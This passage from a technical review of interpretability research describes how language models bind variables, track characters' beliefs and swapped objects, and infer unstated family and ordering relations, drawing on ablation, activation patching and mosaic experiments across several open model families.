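The two sets of results are compatible because Opiełka and colleagues did not test the ABA and ABB rules, and Yang and colleagues varied the tokens but not the format. A head can write the same thing for "ks" as for "iac" but something different when the question is in another format.

### Removing the heads

For each kind of head, Yang and colleagues ranked all 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1 70B by score, ablated them cumulatively from the highest score down, and measured the probability of the right answer on 40 new prompts. That probability fell rapidly to zero for all three kinds.

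For each head ablated in the experiment, the main control instead ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. Matching the layers matters because damage in an early layer can affect everything after it, so a control that removed only late heads would make the early ones look unusually important. But some of the lowest scores were negative, and removing heads that work against the right answer could make the control look better than it should. A second control ablated heads at random and was repeated ten times. In both controls, the researchers had to ablate almost all the heads to get the same collapse.

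The ablations are good evidence that the task depends on these heads, although the results may also depend on what replaced the heads' outputs, which Yang and colleagues do not specify. As with the heads that look up a phone's colour, ablation alone doesn't show what the heads carry. The claim that they carry variables therefore rests on the mediation and similarity results.

### Other models and relations

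The researchers repeated the mediation tests, but not the ablations, in 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect on the task and had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, but all four had heads that passed the tests for symbolic induction and retrieval. Passing the test at the last position therefore does not establish that a model has the earlier symbol abstraction stage.

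Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only when the model or its training data reaches a certain size. Parameter count is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2 2B had all three kinds of head and is only slightly larger than the biggest GPT-2.

They also tested Llama-3.1 70B on analogies. In one task the model had to apply a change such as "i j k" to "i j l" to new letters, and in another it had to supply a synonym or an antonym. The three stages appeared in the same order, but often in different heads. For symbolic induction, the scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so the heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. In the letter task, feed-forward layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The model seems to retrieve a letter first and then find its neighbour in the alphabet, which copying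 can't do. The heads that complete an ABA pattern therefore don't handle abstract rules in general, even within this one model.

### The same variable without the same heads

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, replicated part of the result in small models trained only on such patterns. (Webb is an author of both papers.) Even a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 developed three symbol abstraction heads on this narrow task. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, found that a two-layer model can also learn an abstract template.

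But the symbolic induction and retrieval heads did not appear. Li and Webb found that the model instead kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate directions of the residual stream at the last position. It rotated those directions or left them unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the right token ended up in a direction the output layer uses. They suspect that training on more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but have not tested this.

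They also swapped the variable directly by subtracting the average vector for ABA prompts at the third item and adding the average for ABB prompts, then counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. With enough variety in the training data, it switched nearly every time. When each token had appeared in only one role during training, the model still answered ordinary prompts almost perfectly but hardly ever switched, so correct answers alone are poor evidence of an abstract variable.

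A network without attention also switched every time. Li and Webb obtained the same result, with and without attention, on a binding task in which the input might be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and the answer "tall". Quite different mechanisms can therefore produce a variable or index that researchers can swap, so finding one does not show that attention heads maintain it.

### Items without features

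None of these results bears directly on whether a model encodes several features of an object together. The vector at "ks" may well contain both the token and the variable A, but A is a binding index that records the item's place in a pattern, and the item has no colour or size to combine with it.

The task could be extended to objects with features, as later experiments with pictures do. Suppose the first example is "small orange, big green, big orange". The sizes follow ABB and the colours follow ABA. If the unfinished example is "small red, big blue", the answer is "big red". A retrieval head that copied a whole item would give "small red" or "big blue". To produce "big red", the model would need to retrieve the size from one item and the colour from the other, even if it had encoded both features of each item together. If size and colour followed the same rule, copying whole items and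 copying one feature at a time would give the same answer.

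## Tracking beliefs and swapped possessions

The questions about countries and boxes required a model to follow a single link, such as the one between Alice and France. A question about someone's belief can require two, because the model must match both the person and the thing the belief is about. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models answer such questions and concluded that they collect references to the person, the thing and its state at one word.

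In one of the stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The instructions in the prompt limit characters' beliefs to what they do themselves or see others do. The correct answer is therefore "coffee" for what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" for what she believes the bottle contains, even though the story states what is in it.

### Address, pointer and payload

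Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. Attention heads copy a reference, such as a code for "second character", to two positions. One copy, the address, goes to a position that also holds the payload, which is information the model may use later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position where the model uses that payload. A head there forms its query from the pointer, attends to the position with the matching address, and copies the payload.

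The references are ordering IDs of the kind that Dai and colleagues had found, with a separate count for characters, objects and states. (A state here is what a container holds.) Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and "coffee" is the second state. For the question about Carla's cup, the proposed steps are:

1. As the model processes the story, heads copy the ordering IDs of "Carla" and "cup" to the position of "coffee". These two IDs are the address, and the ID of "coffee" itself is the payload.
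2. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, heads copy their IDs to the final position as pointers.
3. Heads at the final position find the state word with the matching pair of IDs and retrieve its payload, "second state". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second state" then serves as a new pointer. Later heads use it to find "coffee" again and copy the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

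The model can store all three IDs together at "coffee" because that word comes after "Carla" and "cup". Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they process a story before the question. With an address stored next to each piece of information, the model can retrieve whichever piece the question requires.

It is less clear how the model arrives at "unknown". A question about Carla and the bottle combines the second character's ID with the first object's, and no state word has that pair. Suppose each matching ID adds 3 to the attention score. For Carla and the cup, "coffee" scores 6 and "beer" scores 0, so "coffee" gets more than 99 per cent of their shared weight. For Carla and the bottle, both words score 3 and get half each. Some further step would have to turn this tie into "unknown", but the paper's pseudocode covers only questions where both IDs match.

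### Moving references between stories

The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Prakash and colleagues copied vectors between paired stories, one layer at a time, and counted how often the answer changed to the one they had predicted. Each test used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

One test replaced the vector at the final position with the corresponding vector from a second story. In the original story, Bob's bottle contains beer and Carla's cup contains coffee. In the second, Carla first fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. Both stories ask what Carla believes the cup contains. If the copied vector encodes the names "Carla" and "cup", the answer in the original story should stay "coffee". If it encodes the word "tea", the answer should become "tea". If it encodes "first state", the answer should become "beer", which is the first state in the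 original story but the wrong answer in both.

Another test replaced the vectors at the state words. The second story had the original's two sentences in reverse order, and the researchers copied its vectors at "beer" and "coffee" to the same words in the original. Carla fills the cup with coffee in both stories, so if the model finds the answer by matching a vector that contains "Carla" and "cup", the answer would not change. If it matches the second character and second object, the matching vector should now be at "beer".

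They also replaced the vectors at the character and object words. This alone should change the address and the pointer together, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. The researchers therefore held the vectors at the state words fixed to break the match.

| Vectors replaced | Predicted answer | Layers where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Character and object words, state words fixed | beer | 20–34 |
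| State words | beer | 33–38 |
| Final position, if it contains an ordering ID | beer | 34–52 |
| Final position, if it contains the answer | tea | after 56 |

"Tea" appeared in all 80 cases. The order of the layers fits the account that the IDs form at the characters and objects, move to the state words and then reach the final position, where the model replaces the state's ID with the word. As predicted, replacing the character and object words had little effect when the researchers left the state words free to change. In an earlier draft, Prakash and colleagues reported that the subspace they swapped in place of the whole vector had 14 dimensions at the state words, and that those at the final position had at most 30.

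Interventions on whole vectors supported the same account in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Of the 15 models tested, these were the only others that exceeded 80 per cent accuracy both with and without statements about who could see whom.

| Model | Accuracy without such statements | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.31 |
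| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The mechanism therefore generalizes across a wide range of model sizes, but only among models that do the task well. Weaker models might use a less reliable version of it or a different mechanism. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also used the two lookbacks in stories with three characters, three objects and three states, as long as the characters couldn't see each other.

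If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, she should know about the beer. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, based on a "visibility ID" in the sentence about who sees whom. Patching that sentence alone changed "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone did so after layer 31. Between those layers, only patching both worked, as one would expect if the pointer and the address have to match. The researchers also blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences. The results suggested that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, but they describe this as speculation.

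The researchers compared the heads' weight matrices with the subspaces and found that heads in later layers read from the subspace containing the pointer. They didn't ablate individual heads in any of these tests, so the results don't show which heads are necessary. The lookback may not be the only route to an answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes the slot that holds a value from the routing that selects belief or reality, and describes an "asserted" route that reaches the same slot without a lookback.

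### References at one position, features elsewhere

The vector at "coffee" holds one feature of the cup, its contents, along with references to other items. An integrated object representation would need a second feature of the cup at the same position. The ID for the second character doesn't contain the name "Carla", so the model has to use the ID to find the name elsewhere. The vector may also contain the name, but the exchange of state words shows that the model didn't use it to choose the answer.

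For the small orange table, the equivalent would be a vector at "orange" that contains the colour and references to the first object and the first size. If the model needs those references to find "small", erasing the vector could impair answers about both size and colour, which would look like the loss of an integrated representation even though the vector never contained the size. Replacing the vector with the one at "orange" from a prompt about a big orange table would distinguish references from a joint encoding. If the size is again the first one mentioned, the reference to it would be the same in both prompts and the answer should stay "small", whereas a joint encoding would change the answer to "big".

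Researchers have little chance of finding a second feature with these stories, because both containers are opaque and the questions ask only about contents. They could swap the vectors at the state words and then ask who filled a container with coffee. If the answer changed from Carla to Bob, the same position would affect answers about both the contents and the person, although Bob's name could still be stored only at "Bob".

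It is also uncertain whether a state word holds separate IDs for the character and the object. In the basic stories, the first character fills the first object with the first state, so the IDs at each state word always agree, and a single number for the whole event would explain the exchange equally well. Prakash and colleagues did move character and object IDs separately, which changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink, but they did this at the character and object words and in the question, leaving the state words fixed. A single event number at the state word would predict the same results if the model required both the person and the object in the question to match it. A story in which Bob fills both containers could distinguish the two accounts, because the two state words would then have the same character ID but different object IDs.

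### When a later sentence changes the facts

Suppose the text describes the table as small and orange and the phone as green and big, and then says that they swap colours. The vector at "big" may encode the phone as green and big, but that description is out of date after the swap, and later words can't change the vector. The model has to either write a new record after the swap or change how it retrieves the original features.

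Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, investigated a simpler version. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then says to swap the items of Boxes S and R, and asks what Box R contains. One possibility, a global state update, is that the model records the new contents of every box as soon as it reaches the swap. The other, which they call retrieval conditioned rebinding, is that it keeps the original bindings and redirects the search when a question arrives. If the boxes have indices 0, 1 and 2 and a swap involves i and j, the redirection is

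ρ(k) = j if k = i; ρ(k) = i if k = j; otherwise ρ(k) = k.

For Box R, the model would change index 0 to index 1 and retrieve "sock" from the original description.

Patching on 300 examples supported this second account. Information about the sock travelled directly from the original word to the final position, while information about the boxes had its effect mainly after the swap. This is evidence against the model writing a new record that contains the objects themselves, although it could still have written a new list of indices. Oh and Demberg therefore patched the full stop after the swap and asked about all three boxes. This affected the answer only for the box in the original question, which suggests that the full stop carried information about the swap but not a complete updated list. Patching the colon at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect across all the boxes, but this result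 is less informative because everything that determines the answer has to reach that position. The findings held with five boxes and an extra swap.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reached a similar conclusion using different operations and linear decoders. The researchers applied the decoders to CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word of prompts in which objects were added to, removed from or moved between seven boxes. The decoders were less than 30 per cent accurate at identifying which box each mentioned object was in (chance was about 12 per cent), but nearly 90 per cent accurate at identifying whether an object was in the box named in the question (chance was about 50 per cent). The model therefore seems to collect the information relevant to the question without maintaining a full record, although linear decoders could miss a record in another format.

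### A compact circuit for rebinding

To find the heads involved, Oh and Demberg used path patching, which changes the information that one component sends to a particular later component. They worked backwards from the answer in five stages, using 100 prompts and a corrupted version of each with the objects in different boxes. At each stage, they kept the heads that, when patched, most reduced the probability of the correct object. They then removed heads that contributed less than 1 per cent to the circuit's accuracy.

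The proposed circuit runs from group E to group A. Heads in group E write the identity of a box, and heads in group D carry it along the path of the swap. Group C finds the updated position, and group B reads the resulting index. Group A uses that index to attend to the right object and copy it. The researchers adapted these roles from earlier work on a task without swaps, but selected the heads separately for each model. Two of the four models had no heads left in group E, possibly because the information was already in the residual stream.

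To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean, and counted an answer as correct if the right object had a higher logit than the other candidates. The table compares each circuit with random sets of the same number of heads on 300 new examples. The margin is the average difference in logits between the right object and the other candidates.

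| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy: full / circuit / random | Margin: full / circuit / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.34 | 8.87 / 2.76 / −0.57 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.38 | 17.83 / 14.10 / −0.78 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 2.32 / −0.80 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 / 0.84 / 0.38 | 4.72 / 3.70 / −0.52 |

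The circuits are largely sufficient when measured by accuracy, but Gemma2-9B's circuit does much worse when measured by margin. Relative to the random baseline, it recovers (0.89 − 0.34)/(1.00 − 0.34), or 83 per cent, of the full model's accuracy, but only (2.76 + 0.57)/(8.87 + 0.57), or 35 per cent, of its margin. In Llama3.2-3B, isolating the circuit raised the margin above that of the full model, so some of the heads outside the circuit may have been reducing it.

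Oh and Demberg do not report the effect of removing the whole circuit from an otherwise intact model. Path patching shows that the circuit's heads influence the answer, and pruning shows what each head contributes to the circuit, but neither establishes that the circuit is necessary. They acknowledge that the circuit may omit redundant or backup components.

To find out what each group of heads does, they copied only its attention weights from a second prompt, in which the answer was at a different place in the list. In Gemma2-9B, copying group B's weights raised the logit of "rabbit", the object at that place in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control that changed the objects but not the place, the logit of the new object, "egg", rose by only 0.26. Group B therefore helps select which place in the list the model attends to. It had a similar role in Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B, but not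 in Llama3.2-3B.

### The same role in Gemma and Llama

Oh and Demberg next asked whether group B represents the index in the query at the final position, in the keys at the boxes and objects, or in both. Like Feng and Steinhardt, they used differences between average vectors to change index i to index j, but they did this separately for queries and keys.

If a head matches indices, changing the query's index from 0 to 1 should shift the head's attention from items with index 0 to items with index 1. Swapping the indices in the keys should do the same. The two changes together should cancel out, because the query and the keys at the original items would then both have index 1. The table shows the change in the log ratio of attention on items with index j to attention on items with index i. Positive numbers mean a shift towards j.

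| Change | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B behaves as index matching predicts. A shift of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14, and changing both the query and the keys almost eliminates the effect. In the Llama models, changing the query does little, changing the keys has a clear effect, and changing both does not cancel that effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models carry the binding index in both queries and keys, while Llama models carry it mainly in the keys.

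Llama3.2-3B answered only 71 per cent of the questions correctly, but errors don't explain its pattern. On the questions it got right, the shifts were almost the same as on all questions: −0.48 for the query, 1.36 for the keys and 1.73 for both.

The contrast between families is mostly between Gemma2-9B and the Llama models. The effects in Gemma3-12B point the same way as those in Gemma2-9B but are much smaller. After the change to the query, attention switched from one index to the other in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when the query was changed in a random direction. With only two models per family, it's also hard to separate the effect of the family from other differences between the models.

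The queries in Llama models must matter. The question can't alter the keys in the opening description, so if a head attends to different boxes or objects there when the question changes, its query must have changed. The average difference between queries may not capture the relevant part. Oh and Demberg's method assumes that an index corresponds to a roughly linear direction, and they note that the method could underestimate information in another format.

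Attention can also shift without changing the answer. In Llama3.1-8B, changing only the keys at the boxes shifted attention by 1.59 but changed the difference between the two objects' logits by −0.02. Changing only the keys at the objects shifted attention by 0.78 and the logit difference by 2.70. The results for Gemma2-9B were similar. A head's attention pattern therefore doesn't show which of the positions it reads affects the answer.

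Heads with the same role can evidently respond to quite different changes in their inputs, and different heads can use the same format. In CodeLlama-13B, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found little overlap between the heads that bind objects to boxes in the opening description and those that bind objects added later. Yet information about the position of both kinds of object passed through functionally equivalent subspaces. By contrast, when Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, another set of belief stories, the final position again held an ordering ID for the answer in similar layers, but in a significantly different subspace.

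Ranking attention heads by importance shows researchers which heads' queries, keys and copied values to examine, but they need to alter those vectors in each model to learn the format of the representations.

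## Inferring relations that were not stated

Researchers can also study the format of a model's representations without ranking any heads first. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, combined activations from different prompts, across all heads and layers, and used the model's answers to find out what the combination represented. They asked about relations that the text implies but doesn't state. For example, if Alice has a daughter Beth, and Beth has a daughter Carol, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. The model might work this out as it reads and store the result with Carol, or it might store the two stated links and join them when a question requires it.

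### Which models make the inference

The study tested 11 open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and six sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion. In each of 14 settings, the model read two statements about three entities and then a question. Some settings involved family trees or orderings, such as who is taller or which building is further east. In the settings about genes and neurons, a link could be positive or negative, so the model had to work out, for example, whether one gene represses another through a third. The rest involved equivalent propositions and equal variables. The models had to answer in one word, without worked examples or intermediate reasoning.

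The five models (of 11) with more than about 10 billion parameters could make these inferences in most settings. They could still do so when random three-letter strings replaced the familiar names, so they weren't relying on what they had learned about particular names. Much smaller models could complete the ABA patterns, and even Gemma-2 2B did so almost perfectly after ten examples.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that a similar ability emerges late in training experiments. The test gave models three birth years, three statements that each paired two people born in the same year, and a question that required following one of those pairings. After training on 1 trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters were right only about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. No other model in that comparison did better than chance. The point at which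 the ability emerges probably depends on the training data and the task as well as on model size.

The smaller models limit what the study can establish, because the method depends on the model's answers. If a model can't tell who Carol's grandmother is in an ordinary prompt, its answers after an intervention reveal little about how it represents the family. Llama-3.1-8B had this problem in the family-tree setting. The similarities that Qin and colleagues found across models therefore apply only to models that can do the task.

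### Eve takes Beth's place

A model has one vector per layer at each word of the two statements. Qin and colleagues call all the vectors at one word a row, and all the rows together the activation tensor. In what they call a mosaic experiment, they replace some rows with rows from another prompt and hold the resulting mosaic fixed while the model reads the question. The model can then get information about the family only from the mosaic. Unlike head-by-head ablation, this method doesn't require researchers to guess which heads matter, but it also doesn't identify the heads that write or read the information.

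The original prompt in the first experiment reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The second prompt has the same structure but uses the names Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the row at the first "Beth" with the row at the first "Eve", and left the second "Beth" as it was.

If the model stores a relation as an attribute of a person, Eve's row should contain "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If the row instead combines Eve's name with an abstract role, Eve should become Alice's daughter. This might happen because the model tracks word order, or because it fills separate mother and daughter roles in each sentence. In both cases, only the repeated name "Beth" connects the two sentences, so replacing the first "Beth" should break the connection. Alternatively, both mentions of Beth might carry the same label, which the researchers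 call a symbol. Eve would then take on that label, and the model would treat Beth's daughter as Eve's.

| Question | Relation stored as an attribute | Word order or separate roles | Shared label | Answer of Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Eve's mother? | Daisy | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Who is Eve's daughter? | Not determined | Not determined | Carol | Carol |
| Who is Alice's granddaughter? | Not determined | Not determined | Carol | Carol |

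The probability of "Daisy" hardly rose. When asked who Alice's daughter is, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now have the same label. The pattern was similar in every setting and model where the model could do the underlying task.

Two controls tested word order more directly in Gemma-3-27B. In one, the researchers swapped the rows at the first "Alice" and the first "Beth" after the model had processed the text, so that each name received the other's position signal. In the other, they added spaces before the text to record "Alice" at the token position "Beth" normally occupies, and vice versa. If the model worked out the relation from these positions, it should have identified Alice as Beth's daughter, but its answers hardly changed.

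The shared label can't be a full description of Beth's place in the family, because the vectors at the first "Beth" come before the words that make her Carol's mother. Those at "Alice" come before anything about the family. The label must therefore be something that later words can refer to, which this report calls a binding index. It may just be each person's number in order of mention, like the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found. The two controls don't rule this out, because they changed token positions but not the order in which the text introduces the people.

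### Names and roles as separate sums

In the next experiment, the researchers tested whether a row is simply the sum of a name and a label, as in Feng and Steinhardt's account of binding IDs. If it is, moving a person from one role to another should change the row by the same amount whoever the person is. To estimate that change, Qin and colleagues used one prompt in which Daisy is the first of three generations and another in which she is the last. With s₁ and s₃ for the first and last labels, subtracting Daisy's row in the first prompt from her row in the second gives

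δ = (Daisy + s₃) − (Daisy + s₁) = s₃ − s₁.

They then added δ to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's:

Alice + s₁ + δ = Alice + s₃ and Carol + s₃ − δ = Carol + s₁.

The model should now treat Carol as the grandmother and Alice as the granddaughter, and Gemma-3-27B did.

A conjunctive code would not have allowed this. If the model multiplied each name by its role, the difference between Daisy's two rows would be Daisy × (s₃ − s₁). Adding it to Alice's row would give

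Alice × s₁ + Daisy × (s₃ − s₁),

which is a mixture of two people and not Alice × s₃. The successful exchange is therefore evidence that the model can use the name and the label as separate parts, even though they are in the same vectors. It doesn't exclude a small conjunctive component that had little effect on the answers.

The result held in most settings, but not in three of the ordering tasks in Gemma-3-27B (east and west, north and south, and ahead and behind). The researchers suggest that later words may hold copies of the original information, which would conflict with the altered rows. The two equivalence settings can't test the prediction, because if x equals y and y equals z, exchanging x and z changes nothing.

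### Joining links when the question arrives

A model could give each person a location as it reads, so that it doesn't have to join links when asked a question. For example, suppose Alice is in generation 0, each "has daughter" link subtracts 1, and each "has mother" link adds 1. In the original family, Beth is at −1 and Carol at −2, so the model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter from their two numbers, without going back to Beth. Qin and colleagues call this prospective composition. In retrospective composition, by contrast, the model stores only the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and follows them when a question requires it.

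The researchers distinguished the two with a second prompt that differed only in the first relation: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Beth is at 1 and Carol is back at 0, which makes her Alice's sister. They copied the rows from the second "has daughter" through "Carol" into the original prompt. If those rows contain only the link from Beth to Carol, nothing should change, because both prompts state the same link. If they contain Carol's location, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister.

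Carol mostly remained Alice's granddaughter, and results in other models and settings also generally favoured retrospective composition. The clearest exceptions were in family trees. The researchers reversed the roles of the two prompts, so that the original text made Carol Alice's sister and the copied rows came from the text that made her Alice's granddaughter. Gemma-3-27B then answered two of the questions about this mosaic as if Carol were the granddaughter, but answered another according to the original text. Llama-3.1-70B showed an exception even without the reversal.

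Even if the copied rows included a duplicate of the link between Alice and Beth, that would not explain why Gemma-3-27B also had trouble with the link between Beth and Carol, which was identical in both prompts. Locations explain this more easily. In the reversed experiment, Beth's location stays at 1 while Carol's becomes −2, so they no longer have the locations of a mother and her daughter. Qin and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may have both kinds of information, but they don't know what determines which one it uses.

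Plots of the activations in Llama-3.1-70B also support this. The vectors depended on both relations in the text at the second relation word, "daughter", but seemed to depend mainly on the latest one at "Carol". The model had therefore combined some information about the two relations before it was asked a question, even if it mostly answered from the separate links. Information can be present in the activations without being used, which also complicated the experiments on word grids.

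Networks can also learn the location-based solution. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes transformers that, after training on linear regression, represented each item in an ordering with a single number for its rank. If Alice has rank 3, Beth 2 and Carol 1, then Alice ranks above Carol, even if the model has never compared them. The training seems to matter, since the regression task encourages one number per item. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also examines how networks arrange items in order, but its evidence is correlational, and it tests only one existing language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither result shows that the larger models in the mosaic experiments use ranks.

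The timing of the question may also matter. Qin and colleagues always put it last, so nothing earlier in the prompt indicated which pair of people it would be about. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes a task in which the two items to compare appear both before and after a shuffled list of relations. If the question comes first, a model could start combining the relevant relations as it reads them. Repeating the mosaic experiment with the question first would show whether large language models do this.

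If a model joins the links in a chain of facts only when it reaches the question, long chains should be hard, because each link adds a step and the model has a limited number of layers. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their reasoning switched off, on chains of facts placed in the prompt among 16 decoy chains. All three models were at least 94 per cent accurate with up to three links. With six, Kimi fell to 29 per cent and the other two to chance. These results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since a model that updated a location after every link could also accumulate errors. When the facts had to be recalled from training, accuracy was only 37 to 64 per cent with two links, although the models could recall each fact separately.

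### Finding a role from a name, and a name from a role

The experiments so far show what the rows contain, but attention heads use only the keys and values computed from those rows. They match the keys and copy the values. Qin and colleagues call all the keys and values for the two statements the key–value memory.

They propose that the model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" in three stages:

1. It finds Beth's name in the keys and retrieves her label from the matching values.
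2. It follows the link from her label to her mother's label.
3. It finds that label in the keys and retrieves the name "Alice" from the values.

If this is right, the model needs names only in the keys at first and only in the values later. The researchers tested this by replacing selected keys and values with their averages over 100 prompts that had different names but the same relations, to erase the names while keeping the relations.

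| Memory | Names in the earlier layers | Names in the later layers | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys-first | Keys only | Values only | Preserved |
| Values-first | Values only | Keys only | Not preserved |

This is good evidence for the order of the stages. The researchers divided earlier from later layers halfway through the Gemma and Llama models. Dividing the Qwen models there didn't preserve performance, so they moved the division to two thirds of the way through. They suggest that the Qwen models may still be retrieving labels from names after the midpoint.

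To find out how few names the model needs, the researchers started from the keys-first memory and kept erasing the keys and values whose loss they estimated would do the least harm. On "who is" questions about family trees, Gemma-3-27B's performance did not clearly decline until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, still contained names. These were spread across many layers. The keys were mostly at the names and the words right after them, which suggests that some heads copy a name to the next word.

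To answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Beth's mother is Alice, the model can look up the labels for both names and check the link between them, without retrieving a name. Gemma-3-27B could still answer such questions when the researchers erased the names from every value and from all the later keys. The table shows how many keys and values kept their names after the erasure, for yes-or-no questions about family trees.

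| Model | Keys | Values | Share of all keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 47 | 1 | 1.76% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92 | 10 | 1.33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 176 | 20 | 0.99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 616 | 104 | 14.06% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 104 | 9 | 0.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 194 | 1 | 4.35% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90 | 0 | 2.01% |
| Qwen3-4B | 456 | 21 | 8.28% |
| Qwen3-8B | 162 | 1 | 2.83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 237 | 15 | 3.94% |
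| Qwen3-32B | 183 | 30 | 2.08% |

The share falls as models get larger in Gemma and Llama, but not consistently in Qwen. The small models' shares are weak evidence, because a model that does the task badly has little performance for a set of keys and values to preserve. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest share and is also one of the models that couldn't do the task reliably. The share also varies by setting. In Gemma-3-27B, it ranged from 0.73 per cent for neural circuits to 11.42 per cent for gene networks, where the model performed poorly in places.

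These sets are sufficient for retrieval but apparently not necessary. At some points in the procedure, the keys and values that still had names and those that had lost them could each support retrieval when the researchers tested the two groups separately. The model therefore stores the same information in more than one place, and "sparse" describes how little is enough for retrieval, which may be less than the model normally uses.

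### A false memory in one direction

If names and labels point to each other through different keys and values, it should be possible to change one direction without changing the other. Qin and colleagues took the small set of values from which Gemma-3-27B retrieves Alice's name and replaced them with the corresponding values for Daisy. They left every other key and value in the memory unchanged.

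The model still answered that Alice's daughter is Beth, because it could find Alice's label through the unaltered keys. But when asked who Beth's mother is, it followed the link to the same label and retrieved "Daisy". No family tree is consistent with both answers. The change also shows that the small set matters when the rest of the memory is intact, which the erasure procedure alone could not show.

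For yes-or-no questions, the researchers changed keys instead, so that Daisy's name led to Alice's label. The model then answered "yes" both when asked whether Beth's mother is Daisy and when asked whether Daisy's daughter is Beth. The change affected both answers because the model needs to look up both names to answer either question.

Similar changes had predictable effects in most models and settings, but some answers were unexpected in the tasks about speed, east and west, and north and south. The researchers again suspect that redundant copies explain these answers. This would fit the earlier finding that the small sets are not necessary, but the researchers have not tested it in these tasks.

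The false memory doesn't show that the model has two separate records of Alice, one for each direction. In each layer, the model computes the keys and values at "Alice" from the same vector, using different matrices. By changing the values directly, the researchers separated two uses of that vector, but a single integrated record could have supplied both.

### One label, several links

The case for integration is strongest in the first experiment. Replacing one row gave Eve both Beth's mother and Beth's daughter, so the two relations moved together. This resembles Greff and colleagues' standard that an object's features must be able to act as a unit. But Eve's row could not have contained the relation to Carol, who appears only later. The relations moved together because they refer to the same label.

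The name and label share a position, but their sum is not an integrated object representation because the label is a binding index, not a feature. The first occurrence of "Beth" may also hold Beth's link to her mother, but her link to Carol must be stored elsewhere. The main result therefore favours a set of pairwise links over one record per person.

The second relation word complicates this. In "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", both relations involve Beth, and the vectors at the second "daughter" depend on both relations. These vectors are the closest thing to an integrated record in these experiments. The exceptions in family trees suggest that the model sometimes uses such combined information, but the researchers replaced the relation word and "Carol" together, so the results don't show which of the two positions the information came from.

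Qin and colleagues compare the overall mechanism to a classical symbol-processing machine, which applies rules to structured combinations of symbols. They stress that this description is approximate, and suspect that cognitive systems get much of their flexibility from the ways they depart from it. The redundant copies and the family-tree exceptions are two such departures. The paper seems to have no published reply yet.

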